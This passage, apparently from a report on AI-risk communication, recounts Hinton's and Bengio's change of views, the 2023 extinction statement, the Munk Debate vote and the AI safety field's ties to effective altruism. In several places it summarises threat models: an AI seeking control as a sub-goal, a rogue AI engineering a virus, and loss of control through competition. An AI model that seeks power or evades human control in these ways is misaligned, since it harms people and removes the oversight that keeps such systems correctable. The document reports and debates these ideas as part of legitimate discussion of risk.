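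MIRI also planned to produce less new material in 2026 and to help other people raise the alarm with their own audiences, because it had found that people were more receptive to hearing about the problem from sources they already trusted.

A communications specialist who had worked on climate change for over a decade posted a proposal on the EA Forum modelled on the work of Climate Outreach, a British charity that sorts the public into seven groups by their values, studies whom each group trusts, and trains those people to speak. He could find nobody in AI safety who was training doctors, clergy or other trusted non-experts to talk to sceptical adults who weren't looking for information about AI. He expected modest results, with opinion shifting by between a few percentage points and the low teens in the groups the speakers reached. One adviser questioned whether the general public was the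 right audience and suggested trying policymakers and professional bodies first.

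## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as alternative voices

While LessWrong users were debating which professor should speak in Yudkowsky's place, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to speak up. Both had spent decades on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun. Neither Hinton nor Bengio had a reputation for worrying about extinction. Although LeCun did not change his mind, both of them publicly changed theirs between March and May 2023.

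### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton sounded fairly relaxed at first. In a CBS interview published on 25 March 2023, four days before Yudkowsky's TIME article, he said he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years but now thought it might take 20 or less. When the interviewer asked for the chance of AI wiping out humanity and told him he could laugh the question off, Hinton laughed, put the chance somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, and added that it was "not inconceivable".

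News articles quoted only Hinton's words "not inconceivable", so William Kiely posted the full exchange on LessWrong in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* (2023). Kiely could not tell from it whether Hinton thought the chance was even above 1%. Hinton seemed more worried about people misusing AI than about AI escaping control, and had just been talking about what Vladimir Putin would do with autonomous weapons.

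Hinton had not signed the pause letter, because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly before he quit. Fortune reported that he had worked for Google since 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. When the paper implied that he had left to criticise Google, he corrected it on Twitter. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He added that the company had acted very responsibly.

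By the end of that week Hinton was much more explicit. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether AI would become more intelligent than people, and he asked how we would survive that. He also made an argument the AI safety community had used for years, that an AI that can set its own sub-goals will probably discover that more control helps with almost any other goal, and so may seek control without being asked. Some people still suspected the New York Times of exaggerating his fears to make technology companies look bad, and a LessWrong user collected his recent remarks to show that he meant what he said.

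Hinton had assumed that the brain was better than anything running on a computer, but larger systems made him doubt this. Part of his reasoning was that many copies of a digital system can learn from different data and then pool what they have learned almost at once, while people have to share knowledge through speech, at about 39 bits per second. If a computer ever learns as well as a person does, it should therefore soon know far more than any person.

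### Bengio's letter and essay

Bengio changed his mind more gradually and wrote about it at length. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published later in 2023, he recalls reading a preprint of Stuart Russell's 2019 book about the danger of losing control of AI. He understood the argument but carried on as before, because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away.

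When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its failures. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had considered the main missing ability, apparently without any fundamental change in design. Bengio had spent over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. He came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

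Bengio signed the pause letter, and in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* he explained that he probably would not have done so a year earlier. He was concerned about political disinformation, too much power in too few hands, and companies dropping their good habits to compete with ChatGPT. He denied that the letter predicted GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He also distanced himself from much of the writing on existential risk associated with "long-termism", a school of thought that gives great weight to the distant future. He thought harm to people alive today was more tangible.

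Bengio turned to loss of control in May, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023). He starts from two assumptions. The first is that brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle match them. The second is that a computer with human-level learning abilities would overtake us, for the reasons Hinton had given about copying. He concludes that somebody could build a superintelligent AI with goals of its own. He calls such a system "potentially rogue", meaning that it could catastrophically harm a large fraction of humanity, unless its goals guarantee human well-being.

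Bengio then described how a rogue AI could arise. In the simplest case, a person who wants to kill as many people as possible learns how to build one and does so on purpose. It could also happen by accident if, for example, an AI told to fix climate change designed a deadly virus because humans were the main obstacle and its instructions were unclear about what counts as harm. Armies and companies might also give their systems more autonomy to beat their rivals, and the more autonomous systems would then spread because they won. Bengio included counter-arguments to several of his claims and conceded that the harm he described might not occur.

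A LessWrong reader thought Bengio's essay was uniquely useful because it came from "an AI person instead of an AI safety person" and avoided the community's jargon. An EA Forum reader found its central argument unconvincing as stated, reasoning that by the time anyone can build a superhuman rogue AI, everyone else will have powerful AI systems to help defend them. Bengio would have to answer that objection with an argument, because his credentials don't address it.

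### Why people might believe a convert

Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for about two decades, so listeners could easily dismiss another warning from him as more of the same. Hinton's warning was harder to dismiss because he understood the systems as well as anyone alive. If he was right, he had also spent his career contributing to a possible catastrophe, which people don't usually accept about themselves without a reason. Until very recently he had held the ordinary, reassuring view, so whatever changed his mind might also persuade listeners who still held it.

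Researchers who study persuasion call a statement that harms the speaker "costly talk", and find that audiences trust it more than statements that do the speaker no harm. Speaking out probably hurt Hinton's pride more than his finances, since he was 75 and could have retired years before. Bengio also described pain at the thought that he might have contributed to something so destructive, and wrote that some days he wished he could brush the thought away.

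An old experiment fits this account well. Levine and Valle (1975), in *The convert as a credible communicator*, gave people a message against drinking. Some were told that it came from a former alcoholic and others that it came from a lifelong teetotaller. They rated the identical message as more persuasive when it came from the former alcoholic, and were more impressed still if his past drinking had been extreme compared with their own. Hinton resembles the former alcoholic and Yudkowsky the teetotaller. (In fact Yudkowsky was a convert too, since in 2001 he had expected to build a superhuman AI himself, but few people listening to podcasts in 2023 would have known.)

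Lyons, Hasell and colleagues later found the effect in an experiment but explained it differently. For *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, they showed 727 American adults videos of Mark Lynas, an environmentalist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops and then came to support them. One group saw him argue for the crops. The others also heard that he had once opposed them, and some heard what changed his mind.

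Lyons and colleagues found that Lynas's conversion improved viewers' attitudes toward the crops, but viewers did not find him noticeably more credible. They rated his arguments as stronger, by a little over a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that an unexpected opinion makes people pay closer attention to the reasons for it. The longer account of his change of mind worked no better than the short one.

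The comparison behind this result is less clean than it looks, for two reasons. The questions about argument strength asked, among other things, whether an argument had made viewers feel confident about the crops, which is close to the attitude that argument strength was supposed to explain. Also, 54% of the people who saw the plain version of the video said that Lynas had changed his mind, although that version did not mention it.

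If the explanation is right, though, a convert helps mainly by getting people to listen to the argument, and so needs to have an argument ready. Hinton offered almost no argument on CBS in March, while Bengio's May essay is almost entirely argument.

A convert may also change other people's opinions more easily than their behaviour. *Re-Routing Persuasion*, by Conlin, Kumble and colleagues, tested conversion messages on Americans who had not been vaccinated against Covid. These messages improved attitudes toward vaccination more than one-sided messages did, but they did not directly reduce resistance to getting vaccinated. Similarly, someone whom Hinton has persuaded to worry about AI may still oppose any law that slows it down. None of these experiments used a speaker of his standing, so they cannot show how much of his influence came from his conversion and how much from his prizes.

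### LeCun's dissent and the limits of expertise

LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had shared the prize with Hinton and Bengio but thought their warnings were wrong. He called people who warned of severe and imminent risk "professional scaremongers", and said that those terrified of superhuman AI are rarely the ones who build AI models. In a video script on the EA Forum, jai replied that this misrepresented the field, since both of LeCun's fellow prizewinners and the heads of three leading laboratories were worried. jai correctly concluded that nobody could still call the danger a fringe idea that real experts ignore, which was the point most advocates needed to make. jai did not claim that the experts agreed with Hinton.

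*What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) quotes an interview in which Hinton was asked for the strongest argument against his own position and named LeCun. Hinton thought it all depended on whether ChatGPT understands what it is saying. LeCun thought a system has to act on the physical world to understand it. Hinton objected that this was tough on astrophysicists, who "can't act on black holes".

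Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but their expertise had not settled what it means to understand something. On Twitter, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell suggested asking cognitive scientists instead of AI researchers how soon machines would be smarter than people. Hinton replied, "I am a cognitive scientist," which was a good answer, but his background did not make the forecast any easier. In June, Bengio and LeCun took opposite sides in a public debate in Toronto, so the audience could not use the award to decide between them.

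The conversions also show a weakness in both men as forecasters. Hinton had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and Bengio had thought it could take centuries. If they were right in 2023, they had been badly wrong about their own subject for most of their careers. Garfinkel had counted it against Yudkowsky that he expected advanced technology too soon, and by the same standard it should count against Hinton and Bengio that they expected it too late. Admitting a mistake makes a speaker more likeable and perhaps more honest, but the mistake is still evidence about their forecasts.

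Bengio acknowledged that AI researchers are used to running experiments, and that nobody has statistics on what happens when people meet machines smarter than themselves. He said researchers have to reason more like social scientists, with less certainty than they are used to, but should still recommend precautions. He cited the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who disagreed in 1939 about what it meant to be conservative about a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi thought it meant playing down a 10% possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

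### One sentence and several hundred names

The Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May 2023 was an attempt to make a large group, rather than a single doomer, the public face of AI risk. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many others privately shared the concern. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by publication.

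According to its web page, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to open up discussion and create "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. If half the researchers in a department worry about extinction but each expects the rest to laugh, nobody speaks, and everyone takes the silence as proof that the others are not worried. A public list of names lets every researcher see who else is worried, and see that their colleagues can see it too, whereas a private survey would inform only the organisers. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who had pushed for the letter, said people used to mock him for his concern.

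Hendrycks kept the statement to 22 words because he wanted signatures from people who disagreed about which dangers were most likely and which remedies were best. He thought that listing 30 interventions would dilute the message. Few people at the leading laboratories had signed the March pause letter, which contained a specific demand. The May statement contained none, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it.

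The organisers showed the text to a few prominent scientists, including Hinton, before it reached the companies. Nervous employees were therefore being asked to join Hinton, which was easier to explain to colleagues than joining Yudkowsky. Hinton and Bengio also come first on the published list, followed by the three company heads.

Yudkowsky and Soares also signed, but their names appear hundreds of places lower, just above Roman Yampolskiy's. The page labels most signatories either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Lex Fridman, who had interviewed Yudkowsky in March, is listed as an AI scientist, while Yudkowsky is listed among the other notable figures, along with Altman, Bill Gates and the musician Grimes.

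The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) emphasized its signatories' credentials. It lists authors of the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, professors from Chinese universities, and three Turing Award winners, including Martin Hellman, who won for cryptography. Its headline described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a stronger claim than the statement people had signed. They had agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside nuclear war, and someone could believe that while thinking extinction by AI is much less likely than nuclear war.

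That vagueness made the coalition possible, because somebody who put the risk at 1% could sign alongside Yudkowsky, who put it at 99%. The list of signatories therefore shows that many experts took extinction seriously, but not how likely they thought it was. A newspaper reader could see from it that Yudkowsky was not alone in worrying, but would not learn that most of the people who shared his worry gave far lower odds.

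The company heads brought attention and suspicion. IT Brew (2023) remarked that the list read like a who's who of leaders developing the technology they were warning about. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported a complaint that such warnings advertise how powerful the products are and distract from regulating the harm those products already do. Altman also favoured licences for makers of the largest models, which a company with a finished model and a staff of lawyers can get more easily than a new competitor can.

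If giving something up to make a warning makes it more believable, Hinton's signature was more credible than Altman's. Hinton had resigned so that he could speak, whereas Altman kept building what he had warned about. But commercial interest does not fully explain Altman's warnings. In 2015, before OpenAI existed and he had an AI product to sell, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He may have believed that his product was dangerous and also seen that saying so was good for business.

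The organisers' press release began "Top AI Scientists Warn", but the New York Times headline attributed the warning to industry leaders. Readers who distrusted technology companies therefore saw the statement as a message from those companies, although its first two signatories were professors.

### What differed besides the speaker

Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky made different claims about AI risk, so people who preferred Hinton or Bengio to Yudkowsky were choosing a different warning as well as a better-qualified person to deliver it.

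| | Yudkowsky | Hinton | Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | Near-certain if anyone soon builds superhuman AI | "Not inconceivable" in March 2023, later 10–20% | No figure in the May essay, elsewhere 20% |
| Arrival | Nobody can calculate it in advance | 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence |
| Cause | An AI that nobody knows how to control | Misuse by people, or an AI that seeks control to reach its goals | A rogue AI built on purpose, by accident or under competition |
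| Remedy in 2023 | A worldwide halt without end date, backed by force | Research on control, since a halt seemed unrealistic | Treaties, a ban on autonomous systems beyond GPT-4, more safety research |

They differed most about probability. Without naming Yudkowsky, Bengio wrote that expressing "certainty of upcoming doom" and ridiculing the danger as science fiction were both incompatible with an open mind. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he said he would really like to be convinced that there was no need to worry. Doubtful listeners could respond to that without first admitting they had been foolish, which is roughly what Herd had asked for in April.

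Hinton and Bengio were much closer to Yudkowsky on how AI might cause a catastrophe. Both professors worried more than he did about people deliberately misusing AI, which is easier to picture than a machine with its own plans. But when they explained how an AI might turn on humanity by itself, they used the argument about sub-goals that Yudkowsky and others had developed years earlier. Anyone who found that argument silly from Yudkowsky but sensible from Hinton was responding to who made it.

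Hinton was less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about the odds, but unlike Yudkowsky, he did not tell people what to demand. He thought it might be quite sensible to stop developing AI, but completely naive to think anyone would. The title of a WNYC Studios radio interview with him quotes him as saying it is "far too late" to stop the technology. MIT Sloan quotes him calling its development "inevitable" as long as companies and countries compete. His main hope was that they might cooperate because an AI takeover would be bad for all of them.

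Bengio's proposals were in some ways more radical than Yudkowsky's. He wanted an international treaty banning powerful autonomous systems, and he suggested that fear of rogue AI should also lead us to greatly reduce inequality, provide mental health care worldwide and eradicate war completely, so that nobody would need armies. He rejected a world dictatorship with total surveillance, which he thought would not even work. His essay attracted much less hostility than Yudkowsky's article in TIME. His gentler reputation may have protected him. It may also have helped that he put the idea of eliminating armies near the end of a long post on his own website and did not mention airstrikes.

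Hinton and Bengio both drew bad headlines despite their credentials. The BBC reported that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told anyone that. The Canadian broadcaster CBC ran a headline that followed Hinton's warning about extinction with a remark that there was money to be made in the meantime. A journalist had made that remark, and Hinton called the headline dishonest. Hinton was also undiplomatic at times. When asked about Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who had left Google in a dispute in 2020, and others who had raised concerns there, he said their worries were not "as existentially serious" as his own. Researchers who work on bias and discrimination had as much reason to resent that comment as AI developers had to resent Yudkowsky's article.

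### After the spring of 2023

LessWrong users did not expect Hinton to become a campaigner. In a May 2023 interview, he said he would be watching Netflix, seeing his children and working on a new learning algorithm. One user was a little sad about this, and another answered that a man of 75 owed nobody any effort. Hinton did continue to speak out, and his standing rose further when he won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on Boltzmann machines, an early type of neural network, as *Geoffrey Hinton on the Past, Present, and Future of AI* recounts. He used his Nobel speech to criticise companies for chasing short-term profits and to call for "urgent and forceful attention" to AI safety.

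Hinton also proposed a remedy he preferred to resignation. In an interview with TMTPost, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he argued that people should stop trying to dominate a superior intelligence and build one that cares about them as a mother cares about her child. He said such an AI might be able to rewrite its own code but would not want to stop caring, just as most mothers would not switch off their instincts if they could. This is more a goal than a method, and Yudkowsky has always argued that nobody knows how to give an AI the goals we want.

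Bengio moved into institutional roles, first as chair of the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments commissioned after a British summit in November 2023. Yudkowsky could hardly have filled that role, because the chair had to summarise the views of scientists who disagreed with one another. The first full edition came out in January 2025. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI with no goals of its own. He had already written in his May 2023 essay that the safest AI he could imagine would have no agency and would only try to understand the world.

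In October 2025 both men signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* lists Steve Bannon, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the actor Stephen Fry, and Prince Harry and Meghan among the other signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one. That is good evidence that Hendrycks had been right that a policy demand would lose signatories. Signing also brought Hinton and Bengio closer to Yudkowsky's remedy than they had been in the spring of 2023, although the statement included no plan for enforcing a ban.

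Hinton and Bengio spoke alongside Yudkowsky rather than replacing him, often to people who would not have listened to him. He kept receiving invitations, and the New York Times still profiled him as the prophet of doom a year after Hinton's Nobel Prize. Neither professor would have given odds as bleak as Yudkowsky's, so people who wanted the bleakest forecast, whether to believe it or to mock it, still went to him.

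## The Munk Debate as a test of credentialed speakers

On 22 June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued in Toronto that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against them. Critics of Yudkowsky had spent the spring asking for speakers much like Bengio and Tegmark. Bengio had a Turing Award and had recently changed his mind, and Tegmark was an MIT professor whom Herd had named as less strident than Yudkowsky. Unlike podcast hosts, the organisers polled the audience before and after.

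The Munk Debate was an imperfect test of credentialed speakers. Tegmark had come to AI from physics and had led the campaign for a pause, so he was an established campaigner, not a convert. The organisers had also chosen a professor to argue the case before. According to *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), a notice from the research centre CHAI, Russell argued a nearly identical motion against Mitchell on the Munk Debates podcast in February 2021, two years before Yudkowsky went on Bankless.

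### What the four speakers argued

Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator, interviewed all four speakers beforehand, and The Hub (2023) published the transcripts. He told Mitchell that the organisers had deliberately chosen the word "existential" to set a high bar.

LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem". He said nobody could yet explain how to make human-level AI safe because nobody had designed it, just as nobody in 1930 could have made a turbojet safe. He expected engineers to build such systems in stages and to stop if they couldn't make them safe. He also thought the urge to dominate had evolved in social species such as baboons, and that people would not build it into machines. When Griffiths asked what kept him up at night, LeCun said he had a possible design for safe AI but had not built it and did not know whether it worked. He added that he was not worried because he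 had "a solution".

Mitchell thought people were attributing minds to machines that could talk. She said that current systems had no desires and that society had enough layers of protection to absorb a sudden shock. The only plausible route to disaster she saw was a bad actor, but she did not believe AI would give such a person a new way to destroy humanity.

Bengio mainly argued, as he had in his May essay, that a bad actor would almost certainly appear once AI smarter than people was easy to get. Tegmark listed three routes to catastrophe: an AI with a badly chosen goal, a murderous owner with an obedient AI, and a slow loss of control as companies and armies run by AI outcompete those run by people.

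Karl von Wendt, who does outreach work on AI risk, described the debate on LessWrong in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). Each speaker had six minutes to open, then gave a brief rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements. Von Wendt thought the moderation was fair and, if anything, friendly to his side.

### The votes

Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against. Of the audience, 92% said they might change their minds, which Griffiths called extraordinary.

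Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-generated summary of the recording, reports that the voting application failed during the closing vote and that Griffiths asked for a show of hands instead. He promised to email a ballot to everyone who had bought a ticket, and called the debate a draw for the time being. An audience member wrote on the EA Forum that the voting page would not load, and expected that far fewer people had voted the second time.

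The recording briefly showed a final result of 61% to 39%, and von Wendt based his post on those figures. The organisers later published a corrected count of 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives a swing of three points and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog report from the following week, put their gain at 4%. Rounding may explain the difference, since a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is nearly four points.

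Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure is the net change, the percentage who left the motion's side minus the percentage who joined it. The results would be the same if 3 percent had switched, all away from the motion, or if 36 percent had switched away from it and 33 percent toward it. The second case is implausible, but a total between these extremes is quite likely, since nearly everyone in the hall said they were open to persuasion.

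### What a three-point swing can show

An EA Forum user remembered reading that audiences in such debates usually move against the majority, and suggested this was because a side that starts with two thirds of the room has twice as many supporters to lose as the other side.

Suppose both teams were equally persuasive, so that the same share *s* of each camp changed its mind. Bengio and Tegmark would lose 67*s* points and gain 33*s*, for a net loss of 34*s*. A three-point loss needs *s* = 3/34, or about 9%. So if one listener in eleven on each side had switched, the motion would have fallen from 67% to 64% and the organisers would have declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners, although neither team had out-argued the other. (The user hadn't checked whether audiences really behave this way, and asked whether somebody else could.)

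The emailed ballots could have produced the same result without anyone changing their mind. If 40% of the motion's opponents had returned a ballot but only 35% of its supporters, the count would have been 64% in favour. Nobody outside the organisation knew how many people replied. Even if 500 replied and were a random sample, chance alone could easily have moved the result by three or four points.

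Von Wendt suspected that the real shift was larger. He had counted the raised hands of the people visible behind the stage in the video and found almost a tie. Equal persuasion can't explain that, because half of each camp would have had to switch sides to produce a tie. But he counted only the people in shot, and nobody had counted their hands at the start.

The opening figure is also hard to interpret. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* describes a live, sold-out event, so the voters were people willing to buy a ticket to hear four scientists discuss AI. One commenter under von Wendt's post noted that the speakers did not explain what an existential risk was until partway through, and suspected that some people had first voted out of general pessimism about AI. Those people could have changed their vote after learning what the term meant, without changing their views on AI. Another commenter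 pointed out that newspapers had been full of the case for worrying, while the case against had mostly been that such worry distracts from present harms. LeCun and Mitchell may have gained a little just by making arguments the audience had not heard.

Given these problems, the vote is not good evidence that the debate moved opinion in either direction. It is evidence against the large swing towards the motion that von Wendt had expected from speakers of this quality.

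### Why von Wendt thought his side did badly

Von Wendt acknowledged his bias. He considered Bengio and Tegmark's arguments far stronger, had been sure they would win easily, and was dismayed when he skipped to the end of the video and saw the result. An EA Forum reader thought both sides could claim victory, but von Wendt disagreed. He compared the situation to telling people that their building is on fire, and said you have lost if even a few of them decide to stay after hearing the discussion.

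Von Wendt's explanation, which he called highly speculative, was mostly about how the four speakers looked next to one another. Bengio and Tegmark agreed on nearly everything, while LeCun thought human-level AI was coming and would be controllable, and Mitchell thought it was nowhere near. Von Wendt guessed that this disagreement had helped LeCun and Mitchell. In his view, Mitchell made LeCun look reasonable by calling the fears ungrounded speculation, which gave undecided listeners a middle position to adopt.

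He also thought the sceptics' arguments were easier to follow. Most people have heard that people always panic about new technology, but few have considered whether a very intelligent machine might have goals that are bad for us. He wanted future speakers to explain that possibility at the start, keep returning to it, and say explicitly why the familiar reassurances don't apply.

Von Wendt had listed Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10% to 50%. Bengio replied in the comments that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and that it came from a show of hands he had asked for among researchers at a workshop. If a sympathetic listener taking notes could confuse the two probabilities, much of the audience may have done so too.

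For another debate, von Wendt suggested pairing Bengio with someone more extreme, such as Yudkowsky, so that Bengio would look moderate. One EA Forum reader thought Yudkowsky would be a terrible choice for the format and preferred Russell. Another expected Yudkowsky to behave much as Mitchell had, but on the opposite side.

### How the two sides talked past each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also supported the motion, thought much of the debate was about other questions. He listed five ways the speakers had talked past each other.

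One question was whether to count future efforts to prevent a disaster when judging the risk. LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would deal with the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the risk so that engineers would do so. Byrnes compared this to fires in cities, where an outsider can truthfully say that fires hardly ever spread through a whole city, but the fire chief still has to treat the possibility as extremely serious. LeCun and Bengio could have agreed on many of the facts and still voted differently.

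All four speakers also kept arguing about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether chatbots like ChatGPT would lead to it, although the motion had no deadline. Byrnes was most annoyed with his own side on this point, because Bengio came close to conceding that the worry only makes sense if superhuman AI is less than 20 years away. Bengio doesn't seem to believe this, since he had told Griffiths that work should start now whether the danger was three years away or thirty.

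Two more items on Byrnes's list were changes of subject. Everyone, including the moderator, drifted into discussing what governments should do, although a person can think AI is an existential threat and still oppose a ban. Byrnes, for example, was weakly against banning large training runs. Mitchell argued that talk of extinction was a dangerous distraction from misinformation and bias. Byrnes answered that this assumes the motion is false. He thought the chance of extinction was above 10%, high enough to deserve attention whatever other problems exist, though a negligible chance would deserve none. Finally, he complained that both sides chose arguments partly for the mood they created, which he considered a good way to win a debate but a bad way to find out who is right.

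The LessWrong post *Munk Debate on AI* (2025) found that the speakers hardly debated the literal motion. Tegmark said he was only arguing that the risk was "not zero percent", and LeCun said it was negligible, so someone who puts the risk at one in a million could agree with both.

David Krueger, who had pushed for the extinction statement, wanted the pair to emphasize that low bar more. In a comment on von Wendt's post, he advised future speakers to begin by telling the audience how little they had to prove, then list the replies they expected and explain why each one failed. This might well win more votes, but it would make them less informative, because agreeing that the risk is above zero commits a listener to almost nothing.

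### Too vague, or simply out-argued

A reader of Byrnes's post blamed Bengio and Tegmark's caution. The reader thought people who warn about AI risk, especially Yudkowsky, tended to draw an exponential curve, panic, wave their hands and say "boom". In the reader's view, Bengio and Tegmark had tried to avoid that style, but their case was vague and watered down and left out key arguments. The reader wanted clear, step-by-step stories of how AI causes a catastrophe.

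Byrnes thought an audience that hears one specific disaster will look for the flaw in it, and Kulveit had avoided such stories in his Czech interviews for a similar reason. Someone else in the discussion asked what the alternative was, since "the AI will find a way because it's really smart" convinces nobody. Two podcasters from outside the AI safety community, Tim Scarfe and David Foster, also argued in MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary* that Tegmark never gave a credible mechanism for the growing "blast radius" he attributed to AI. Tegmark had named three routes to disaster in his opening statement, but he had only six minutes, which left little time to explain how each could happen.

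A commenter under von Wendt's post thought the simpler explanation was that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points. The commenter argued that AI would probably help with other existential risks, that the usual stories of sudden takeover were incoherent, and that the most intelligent people are not the ones who seek power. The commenter also said that Tegmark had relied on appeals to authority and on demanding that his opponents prove there was no danger, and regretted that anyone had invited him. Von Wendt's surprise at the result suggested to the commenter that LessWrong was an echo chamber.

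The same commenter nevertheless moved slightly closer to Bengio's view, mainly because the sceptics had only said things the commenter already knew and accepted. So a listener can think one side argued better and still move towards the other. The Munk audience voted only on the motion, so the result did not measure which side they thought had argued better.

An EA Forum user who was sceptical of AI doom also preferred Bengio to Tegmark, his debate partner. The user called Bengio the best debater of the four because he was calm, focused on malicious users and admitted how uncertain he was, but thought Tegmark's repeated requests for probabilities would annoy anyone outside the movement. Both men were professors defending the same motion, so a university post can't explain the difference. It might be explained by Bengio's award, his conversion, his manner, or his choice of a danger that even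 Mitchell found plausible.

### Why credentials did not settle it

The audience heard particular speakers make particular arguments, with equal time for the other side, and then voted once, by email. The vote therefore does not separate the effect of the speakers' credentials from the effects of their arguments and the format. Doing that would have required a controlled comparison, which Herd's argument also lacked.

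Still, the debate showed a limit to what many of the critics had hoped in the spring, that a professor would be believed where Yudkowsky was not. Credentials help most when the professor speaks alone. In Toronto, LeCun's Turing Award offset Bengio's, and any prominent professor who warns of extinction will sooner or later share a stage with someone equally distinguished who disagrees.

Bengio and Tegmark escaped the complaints about arrogance and certainty that had followed Yudkowsky, but not the complaint about missing steps. Two of lilly's friends had made much the same complaint about the TIME article. The remedies people proposed afterwards concerned preparation more than rank. Krueger and von Wendt both wanted the speakers to arrive with a framework and with answers to predictable objections. One commenter suggested replying "You mean, like, nuclear weapons in the 1930s?" to Mitchell's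 claim that worries about science fiction distract from real harms.

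## Separating AI risk from effective altruism after the FTX collapse

In 2023, while some people argued about Yudkowsky, others argued about whether AI safety should keep its tie to effective altruism (EA). A movement's name, like a speaker, affects how people hear a warning. People who have heard good things about a charity movement may be more willing to listen to its members than people who know it only from a fraud trial. Most people don't go on to judge the argument itself, because that takes much longer than judging the group.

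Podcast hosts can replace one AI risk guest with another in a week, and the AI safety field can change its name almost as quickly, but it can't change who funded it, where its staff met, or what they wrote on the EA Forum under their own names.

### FTX and the Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried was the best-known effective altruist when his crypto exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. He had gone into finance to earn money to give away. His Future Fund, run almost entirely by effective altruists, had promised large sums to AI safety, and it closed when the exchange failed. A year later a jury convicted him of fraud.

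Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher at Oxford who had founded the EA Forum, drafted *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX* in February 2023. He estimated that about $10 billion had been stolen and guessed that between 200 and 800 effective altruists had lost jobs, savings or reputation.

Commenters under Carey's post disagreed about how much the movement was to blame. One compared EA to someone who lends out a car and then learns that the borrower used it in a heist, and thought Bankman-Fried would have started an exchange and committed fraud even if he had never heard of EA. Another replied that about one person in a million belongs to the movement, yet it had produced about a tenth of history's worst frauds, making the risk 100,000 times higher among its members. That figure means very little because it rests on one fraudster, and most people never get the chance to run a crypto exchange. More convincingly,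 the same commenter pointed out that effective altruists had supplied most of the early money and staff for Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and that his promise to give his wealth away was a large part of his public image.

Leaving EA would change how the AI safety field looked. If EA's ideas or habits made Bankman-Fried's fraud more likely, leaving might also help the field avoid another scandal, but not if he would have committed fraud anyway.

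### Reasons to separate

Carey's first reason was guilt by association. He imagined a recruiter asking a student about EA, the student asking whether that was the thing that donated $1 billion before FTX defrauded people of $10 billion, and the recruiter having no answer. He thought people in government and policy had a lot to lose, because their colleagues would be more likely to connect them with EA as the movement grew.

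Carey also questioned why anyone worried about extinction should recruit through EA, since this took people through moral philosophy and global health first. People who favoured this route had given him three reasons: EA was unusually persuasive, AI risk was too weird to explain directly, and people who arrived through EA's ethics were more trustworthy. Carey thought FTX had weakened the first and third reasons. He thought AI risk had also become easier to explain because of popular books and AI itself. The reaction of lilly's four friends to the TIME article supports him on this, since the article never mentioned effective altruism.

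A second reason was that people can fear AI without accepting EA's ethics, which ask them to compare all causes impartially and often to give weight to animals and future generations. David Manheim, an EA Forum user, wrote that many "EA" AI safety people he knew did not accept these ideas. They just wanted to stop a threat they expected soon, and he was happy for them to do so. The EA label could also hide AI safety work from people interested in it. Another user, David Nash, met someone at a 2023 EA conference in London who had come from an AI safety fellowship but had not realised the conference would cover AI safety until somebody suggested going.

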